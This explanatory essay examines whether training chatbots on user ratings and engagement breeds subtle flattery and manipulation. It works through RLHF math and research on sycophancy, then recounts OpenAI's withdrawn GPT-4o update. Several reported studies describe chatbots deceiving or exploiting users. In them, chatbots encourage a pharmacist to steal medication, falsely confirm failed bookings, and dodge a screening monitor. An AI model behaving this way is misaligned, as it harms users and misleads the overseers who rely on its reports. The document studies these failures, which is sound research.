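# Whether optimising chatbots for user satisfaction and engagement leads to manipulation that users do not notice

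## The worry and the terms needed to discuss it

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The companies that make them want people to like the answers and come back, so they use ratings and usage figures to help shape how the next version behaves. Since 2022 researchers have documented sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers in this and neighbouring fields for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* Of these, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 89% agreed that training on human preferences is its primary cause.

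Much of the research concerns blatant cases, such as a chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Subtler cases, involving small amounts of flattery or reassurance, are harder to study. Flattery here means praise or agreement offered because it pleases, whether or not it is deserved. Reassurance means wording that lowers a user's doubt or worry, with or without good grounds. People might not notice either in a single exchange, but both might still shift their judgement over many exchanges.

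The worry consists of five claims: developers optimise chatbots for approval and use; flattery and reassurance raise both; users do not notice the flattery or reassurance; users' judgement suffers; and this kind of influence is manipulation. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is neither rational persuasion nor force, though philosophers dispute what else it requires.

Any of these claims could be false while the rest are true. Developers might give ratings and usage little weight beside accuracy. Users might dislike flattery and rate it down. They might notice it and discount it, or miss it and still decide just as well because they received the facts. Poorer judgement does not by itself show manipulation either, since a confusing textbook leaves students worse informed without manipulating them. Evidence for one claim also does little to support the others. In *Sycophantic AI decreases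 prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which even a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. This is evidence about the effect on users' judgement, and it would hold even if no developer had ever trained a model on ratings.

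### Two replies about a café

Suppose a user is thinking of leaving her office job to open a café. She types out a detailed plan and asks a chatbot whether she should go ahead. Her savings would last eight months, and a café of the size she plans usually needs a year or more to break even. But the rent is low, and she once managed a café for three years.

Reply A reads: "The main risk is running out of money. Your savings cover eight months, and a café this size usually needs a year or more to break even. The low rent and your three years as a manager help. You could close the gap by taking out a loan or keeping your job part-time."

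Reply B reads: "It's clear how carefully you've thought about this. The rent is low, you've managed a café for three years, and while the main risk is running out of money, since your savings cover eight months and a café this size usually needs a year or more to break even, you could close the gap with a loan or by keeping your job part-time. It's normal to feel nervous before a step like this, and plenty of people have taken it and been glad they did."

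B includes everything in A and contains nothing false, but it gives the shortfall less emphasis. The shortfall comes first in A and has its own sentences, whereas B mentions it in a subordinate clause, after two advantages and before a remedy, and ends with something comforting.

A user who received only B would find nothing in it to correct. B looks suspect when compared with A, or with a few hundred other replies from the same chatbot. If the chatbot also tells people with careless plans that they have thought carefully, the compliment carries no information about her plan, even if it happens to be true. The user cannot see those other conversations. She may also be better off with B. Perhaps she is timid and the plan is sound once she takes the loan, and a good friend might have said much the same thing.

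### How a chatbot acquires its manner

The tone of reply B could come from several stages of training. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment well. This base model can continue almost any kind of writing but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then teach it to answer them through supervised fine-tuning, which means training it further on example requests paired with good answers. In a May 2025 explanation of how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI described these as ideal responses written by humans or by existing models. If many of the example answers open with a compliment, the chatbot's replies will tend to open with one too.

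The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score highly on a reward. The reward can be almost anything a developer can compute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first compare or rate a large number of answers. Developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training shifts the chatbot towards whatever scored well. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this extra stage is needed because example answers vary in quality and a model that only imitates them is often poor at capturing finer preferences. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using methods that the textbook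 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls direct alignment algorithms.

If raters choose B over A even slightly more than half the time, a reward model trained on their choices will score answers like B a little higher, and the chatbot will write more of them, without anyone having asked for flattery. But developers seldom reward human approval alone. OpenAI refers to reward signals from a variety of sources, and a developer can, for example, reward a mathematical answer for matching the known solution, whether or not anyone liked it. How much approval shapes a chatbot therefore depends on how heavily the developer weights it, which outsiders usually cannot see.

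User approval and usage can also influence a chatbot after training, when a company chooses which version to release. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their ratings and usage. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to evolution. If updates were random mutations, only those that kept users would survive. Making a chatbot more helpful keeps users, but so might making it agree with them more, or making it reluctant to say "I don't know" in case users then try a competitor. The post infers that retention is the main measure in such tests from ordinary commercial practice, not from company disclosures. It also concedes that the selection pressure is weak, since each test gives only a yes or no on one update, and doubts that A/B testing has shaped chatbots much so far.

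### What satisfaction and engagement metrics record

A satisfaction metric measures how much users like answers, using thumbs-up rates, survey scores or choices between two answers, for example. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in teaching its models how to behave. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI notes in a passage reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2025).

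An engagement metric measures how much people use a product. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a deployed data-analysis chatbot, gives a typical set: questions per user, the share of users who start at least three sessions in a month, the share who return exactly seven days after their first visit, and the share of sessions with three or more questions. Between July and October 2026, as the developers improved the system, questions per user rose by a factor of 1.36 and the seven-day return rate by a factor of 2.39. The developers compared two months rather than two random groups, so the sporting calendar may explain some of the increase. *SkillChain* (2026) adds two metrics for a shopping assistant: the seconds a user spends on the page and the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end of the reply. These metrics don't measure whether an answer was right or whether the user was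 glad to have it.

Companies know that usage is an ambiguous sign of usefulness. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product often means it worked. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That inference holds only if nothing else brings people back. The measure counts the prospective café owner the same whether she returns because reply B cheered her up or because reply A saved her from bankruptcy.

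A user can be satisfied with little engagement. Someone who asks how many grams there are in an ounce, reads "about 28" and closes the window is satisfied after one message. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) ranked several chatbots that recommend products or films by automatic measures, and compared each ranking with the one from users' own satisfaction scores. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the ranking by rate of successful recommendations agreed with the satisfaction ranking at 0.67. The ranking by success relative to conversation length agreed more closely, at 0.78. The difference is modest, but it is evidence against the idea that longer conversations are more satisfying.

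A cliffhanger can prolong a conversation without making people expect to enjoy it more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for fifteen minutes and then said goodbye. When it replied with a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. In a follow-up experiment, people who received the cliffhanger were more curious than those who received an ordinary goodbye, but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than they did.

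Few participants seemed to mind that line. A rougher one, in which the companion grabs the user by the arm and says "No, you're not going", drew negative replies in about a third of the cases that the researchers sampled. Yet people sent an average of 1.59 further messages after it, several times the number after a plain farewell. Some of those extra messages were complaints, which an engagement metric counts as use. Milder hooks may also annoy users when repeated. In early 2026 ChatGPT was ending many answers with teasers like "You'll never believe…". TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut them back that March. By then, the site's AI editor had published instructions for switching them off.

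A company that tracks both usage and ratings can detect a cliffhanger, because usage rises while ratings stay flat or fall. If the worry is right, the company could not detect Reply B this way, because a pleasant answer would raise both the user's rating and her chance of returning.

### Which behaviour counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy has had several meanings in this field. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the term to the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of the later consequences. The popular definition since then, from Sharma and colleagues, is favouring responses that match a user's beliefs over true ones. Reply B would not meet that definition, because everything in it is true. It could meet the broader definition that *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more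 effortful and less satisfying* (2026) starts from, which is agreement "even when that agreement is not warranted". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) locates the problem at the boundary between social alignment (fitting in with the user) and epistemic integrity (staying true to the evidence). On that view, some accommodation is fine, and the question is when it starts to reduce accuracy.

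*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that "complacent" describes language models more accurately than "sycophantic", because a sycophant fawns to gain something and a language model has no interests or notion of advantage. Most researchers avoid this objection by using "sycophancy" for a pattern in a model's answers, regardless of motive. That pattern can do harm whether or not the model has motives, though motive may matter again when a model is accused of manipulation.

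Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviour by whether it concerns the user's opinions or the user as a person, and by whether it is stated plainly or conveyed through tone, framing and omission. Reply B falls into several of these categories. Its opening compliment openly praises the person, it buries the risk through framing, and its closing comfort works through warmth. But most of the papers (44) dealt with models that openly give way on a checkable fact. Sixteen dealt with slanted framing of matters of opinion, and only 5 with comfort that works through tone or by avoiding unwelcome feedback.

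The experts in the survey were also unsure about this last area. They rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. Favouring a user's opinion scored about the same whether a model did it openly or through framing. So a good score on one test of sycophancy is weak evidence of how a model does on replies like B. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark built on factual pushback, and the least sycophantic on another built on social validation and framing.

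Reply B also lacks the features that protect people from more familiar kinds of influence. Crude flattery is easy to spot. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT's replies gushing, users complained within days and OpenAI withdrew it. If the reply had made a false statement about break-even times, the user could have checked it against a second source. If it had recommended a particular bank's loan under the label "sponsored", the user would have known who stood to gain and could have discounted the advice. Reply B would pass a fact-check and carries no label, and its one compliment is no bigger than those people give each other every day.

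## How training on approval selects for flattery

Two formulas describe how much more often training will make a chatbot write a kind of reply that raters slightly prefer. The Bradley-Terry model converts raters' choices into rewards, and a second formula describes the chatbot that training on those rewards would ideally produce. According to these formulas, a chatbot can end up writing that kind of reply most of the time, even if the preference was too slight for any rater to notice.

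### From choices to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a number, its reward, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of B − reward of A)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function. When the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it wins 95% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

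Suppose flattering answers like B win 52.5% of comparisons with plain answers like A. Inverting the formula gives the reward gap as the natural logarithm of their odds of winning, here log(52.5/47.5), or about 0.1.

Nobody would notice this preference while rating. Someone who judged 100 pairs would pick the flattering answer 52 or 53 times, which could easily happen by chance. The difference would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking an effect seriously, only after about 1,600 comparisons. Raters also disagree a good deal about everything else. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% even for trained raters. But public collections of comparisons contain tens of thousands of pairs, enough for a reward model to learn a difference of this size.

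### From rewards to a chatbot

A developer who trained for reward alone would get a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a question that has two possible answers. If 51% of raters prefer one of them, the trained chatbot gives only that one, and the other 49% of raters might as well not have voted. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training then aims for the highest value of

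average reward − beta × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Beta sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible chatbot under this objective has a simple form, which *EXACT* (2026) derives in a few lines. Write p for the probability that the original model gives a certain answer, and q for the probability after training. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. For that to hold, the quantity reward − beta × log(q/p) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

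q ∝ p × exp(reward / beta)

where the symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to sum to 1.

With two kinds of answer, training therefore multiplies the odds of the flattering kind by exp(gap / beta). Suppose the original model flatters in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 4, and beta is 0.05. Dividing the gap of 0.1 by 0.05 gives 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4. The odds become 7.4 to 4, so the trained chatbot flatters in about 65% of its answers.

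A 52.5% preference can produce a jump this large because training with a low beta multiplies the odds by the same factor repeatedly. With beta at 1, training multiplies the odds once by 52.5/47.5, or about 1.1, so a chatbot that began by flattering half the time would end at 52.5%, matching the raters' preference. With beta at 0.05, training applies that factor twenty times.

| Beta | Training multiplies the odds by | Share of flattering answers, from 20% |
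|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.02 | about 150 | 97% |

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that several rounds of training are in theory equivalent to a single round with a smaller beta, if each round measures drift from the latest model instead of the original one. For example, ten rounds at a beta of 0.5 match one round at 0.05. No single round would raise the share of flattering answers by more than about five percentage points, so a company comparing each version with the last might see little to worry about.

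### When a slight preference stays slight

The table shows that a large beta keeps the effect small. No fixed value of beta counts as large, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. The formula describes training that runs to its end point, but developers can stop sooner. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion without removing it, because training still moves toward the same end point.

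The result also depends on the original model, because this kind of training multiplies the flattery already there. If the original model flattered in only one answer in a thousand, the same reward gap and a beta of 0.05 would raise that to about seven in a thousand. The example answers that developers use in supervised fine-tuning can therefore limit how much flattery there is for later training to multiply.

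A competing reward for accuracy can cancel the effect or reverse it. Suppose flattering answers are less accurate, and the accuracy reward lowers their score by 0.15 on average. The net gap is then −0.05, and with beta at 0.05 the share of flattering answers falls from 20% to about 8%. But this works only where flattering answers are less accurate. Reply B contains every fact in reply A, so a reward for correct facts would give both replies the same score, and the share of flattering answers would stay at 65%.

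### What raters' choices contain

The example assumes that raters slightly favour flattery and that the answers are otherwise alike. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the study that prompted much of this research, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such a preference in real data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices that the AI company Anthropic collected. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were. The researchers then fitted a regression to find which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices.

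Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors that an answer would be chosen, though not always the strongest. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also chosen more often, other things equal.

In the formula, a win rate of only 56% with a beta of 0.05 would take flattery from 20% of answers to 97%. Sharma and colleagues found more mixed effects in practice. They first took the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2, generated up to 32 answers to each prompt, and kept the one it scored highest. This made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model came to repeat users' mistakes more often. It also increasingly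 gave warmer feedback on a poem or argument when users said they liked it or had written it, which is closer to reply B. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 common misconceptions to compare corrections with persuasive answers that agreed with the user. A reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who compared the agreeing answers with the explained corrections mostly chose the corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of these crowdworkers had stated the misconception, so they had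 less reason than a real user to enjoy the agreement.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why results can differ on whether training increases flattery. The worked example gives every flattering answer the same bonus, but in practice the bonus varies, and so does the quality of both flattering and honest answers. The paper proves that training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(reward / beta) among the original model's answers. Under light training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can be enough to cause this increase, even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

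Even if most raters prefer agreement, training on their approval may not select for flattery. The Bradley-Terry model turns a 52.5% win rate into a reward gap of 0.1, but a 99% win rate into a gap of 4.6. If raters mildly prefer agreement in most pairs and overwhelmingly reject it in a few, the rejections can outweigh the mild preferences.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger pools made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, so optimising for approval improved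 honesty on most questions but damaged it on a large minority. Every question had a correct answer that a reward model could identify, which is not true of the choice between replies A and B.

### Whose approval, and of what

The strongest evidence against a general taste for flattery comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026). The researchers graded answers in three public datasets by how far they validated what the user had said, and checked whether the validation was warranted. Most often, the two answers in a pair tied for validation. In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, the preferred answer was more validating in 15.8% of pairs and less validating in 14.3%. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won 52.5% of the time, the same figure as in the worked example. It won about 59% of the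 time in hh-rlhf and in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots.

Much of this preference was reasonable, since it was often strongest when the user was right, such as when the preferred answer confirmed a correct fact the user had stated. Counts like these also do not control for other differences between the answers, so they cannot be used directly in the formula as a reward gap for flattery.

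The datasets differed most for users who made unjustified moral claims or misjudged a situation with other people. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was only 3.4 points in hh-rlhf, and in Community Alignment raters preferred the less validating answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters are users judging replies to their own messages, whereas the hh-rlhf crowdworkers were asked to judge as if they had written the requests. The pattern fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that rewards favour sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is weak support. The conjecture matters for chatbots because a thumbs-up nearly always comes from the person who asked.

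Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that warranted agreement could also be a problem, because a reward model trained on many cases where the user was right might learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. They did not test this by training a chatbot on the datasets.

Replacing human raters with a language model does not reliably solve the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward fitted to the choices of Gemma, a Google model instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward still gave it a positive weight. The proposed remedy is to forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviours, but the developer must list those behaviours first.

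The wording of a grading guide can also make a model sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading guides for 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views and marked down answers that challenge them. The researchers then trained one of Meta's small Llama models with each guide and, separately, with a guide that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained for the attractive values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, against 36.9% for their counterparts. This small gap appeared for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some led to more inappropriate agreement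 than their opposites and others led to less.

A model can also learn sycophancy from training data that contains nothing resembling flattery. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model was trained on seemingly neutral comparisons in which the preferred answers all came from a more sycophantic model and the rejected ones from a less sycophantic model. The trained model became more sycophantic. The signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset, so deleting a few bad examples could not remove it.

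### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up

Users judge their own conversations, often after telling the chatbot a good deal about themselves, whereas crowdworkers usually judge a stranger's conversation and the chatbot knows nothing about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to study what a chatbot might learn from users' approval, because repeatedly deploying a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

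The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. For most conversations, a second copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that can learn from ratings of single answers without comparing two answers to the same question. The updated chatbot held new conversations for the next round.

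The conversations covered four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A wish to do something harmful, such as gambling, taking drugs or stealing | Encouraged it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket, room or table, which fails because of a technical error | Reported success, carried on as if nothing had failed, or cast doubt on the plan |
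| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something risky, such as smoking | Left out the drawbacks and made the user more likely to try it |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Agreed strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some replies in the action-advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medication taken from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the first chatbot, developed similar problems.

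In another version of the therapy setting, only some simulated users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when the first group made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. At first it could identify the susceptible users from notes describing them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. When the only difference was an arbitrary one, that susceptible users liked red and others liked blue, it learned to target the susceptible users faster than it had with the notes. When the opening messages were identical, it had to tell the groups apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. There, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

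A company that looked at average behaviour could miss this problem, because the chatbot treats 98% of its users well. Williams and colleagues also ran their trained models on two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a test for toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from it.

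Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A man three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him through the week at work, and the model wrote that the drug was necessary for his job and his sense of hope. When the same man was described as open to alternatives, it warned him against relapsing. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this is poor evidence of a plan to exploit anyone. It does suggest that training on approval can produce justifications for harmful advice as well as the advice itself.

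### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on therapy talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, screen the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles, one with a stricter five-point scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

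Screening stopped the booking assistant from telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The screening model let many of these replies through, even though it had access to the technical error and instructions to watch for chatbots hiding such errors. Users would also find this behaviour harder to detect than a false confirmation, because they would eventually discover that they had no ticket but might never suspect that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip.

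In therapy conversations, the screening model filtered out most of the obviously harmful examples, and those that remained were much milder than the chatbot's typical output. The chatbot trained on them still learned to behave harmfully. It seems to have generalised from borderline cases that each looked acceptable. There is a similar worry about small doses of flattery.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward itself. They calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the worked example, that penalty is 0.1, which cancels the flattering answers' advantage and keeps their share at 20%. But the developer needs a way to detect agreement reliably during training, and the researchers acknowledge that models often convey a stance through selective framing, which is hard to tell apart from neutrality.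 Reply B, for example, frames the eight months of savings selectively.

### What simulated users can show

An obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues built the result into the experiment. They instructed a language model to play users who reward bad advice, and the chatbot learned to give it. They also admit that some details were unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and in the action-advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful step tended to have a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

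Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users need to behave this way, since the chatbot learned to target 2% of users as readily as all of them. People may reward validation or give a thumbs-up before the harm becomes apparent. In the booking setting, users need not be gullible, because they cannot see the failure and so have no reason to give a thumbs-down. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from around the same time, in which training on feedback led models to mislead real human evaluators. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, and they do not estimate how often it does.

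This reply is convincing but limited in scope. The experiment shows that models trained with a common method learn to find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, including rare ones, and that standard tests can miss this. It didn't measure how many real users have those weaknesses or how strongly they would reward mild flattery. The simulated users often rewarded gross misconduct, which is mostly what the researchers measured. A judge looking for encouragement to steal medication would find nothing wrong with reply B. Companies such as OpenAI, which collects thumbs-up feedback from real users, are better placed to find out what people reward.

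### How safety training and the setting change the result

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, a follow-up from April 2026, shows that the outcome is far from automatic. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models of various sizes in adapted versions of three of the settings, leaving out booking assistance. Half the simulated users were susceptible and half were not. They mainly measured how much more harmfully a model treated the susceptible users.

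In therapy talk, larger models were much less exploitative. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model was less exploitative than every smaller one. In action advice and political questions, larger models were more exploitative, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Therapy talk and action advice involve similar problems, so the researchers changed the action-advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. Larger models became less exploitative only when the researchers also removed differences in how users wrote in the two settings. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, such as being given a therapist's role, but they are also better at detecting when a user's tone seeks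 validation and providing it. Most people who ask a general-purpose chatbot about opening a café write in that tone and give no explicit sign that caution is needed.

Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had never had safety training, and in therapy conversations these became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots, so size alone did not protect the larger models. The researchers think safety training protects models by making harmful answers so rare that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce, much like the model in the worked example that flatters once in a thousand answers. Their training method, GRPO, reinforces the better of several answers the model writes to each prompt. Williams and colleagues instead used KTO, taking one answer to each of 160 prompts and keeping the ten best and ten worst, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training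 data if it scored well.

The buffer can also fail late in training. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in exploitation for the first half of training, then became more exploitative than the two smallest models. For this model and most others, early behaviour did not predict later exploitation. A standard sycophancy test given before training predicted which models would become exploitative in action advice, but not in therapy conversations.

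In therapy conversations, several larger models earned high ratings from the simulated users while giving little harmful encouragement. In both advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to earn higher ratings, while refusals and referrals to a professional earned lower ones. The ratings came from a language model whose scores agreed poorly with those of a second language model, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether real users would reward the same things.

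## What happened when companies tuned chatbots on ratings and usage

OpenAI and Meta have each described training chatbots on signals from real users. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users had preferred in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. Meta trained the AI characters in its apps to be more engaging, and nearly every new version was, but it found that users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to flattering replies.

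### How GPT-4o became more flattering

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of the April update, OpenAI says it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Staff often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

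Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post-mortem does not describe that signal or give any weights, but the explanation fits the worked example, where a competing reward for accuracy could cancel a slight preference for flattery.

OpenAI also saw cases in which memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Some of the flattery may have come from the system message, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, rather than from training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour.

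### The A/B test and the testers' doubts

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some of ChatGPT's users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Satisfaction and engagement both favoured HH, so comparing them would not have raised suspicion.

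Neither account gives the size of HH's lead or how much of it came from flattery. The versions differed in several ways, and users may have liked HH's memory or its answers to science questions. Evidence about GPT-4o more generally suggests that users were not drawn mainly by its intelligence. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that relying on user feedback significantly raised the number of daily users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump".

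The blogger ziyunli quotes further details from the Journal's report. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning on OpenAI's own tests. Users were therefore probably responding to something else, which could have been flattery, clearer layout or a friendlier tone. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

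OpenAI's Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also checked new versions before release by talking to them at length, which staff called a "vibe check". The team said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. These testers had an advantage over ordinary users because they knew how earlier versions behaved and were looking for changes in manner.

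The two accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. The post-mortem says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In either case, the testers' impressions were their only evidence against favourable metrics. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from users, and a week later described the decision as "the wrong call".

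### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The post-mortem also describes more serious behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

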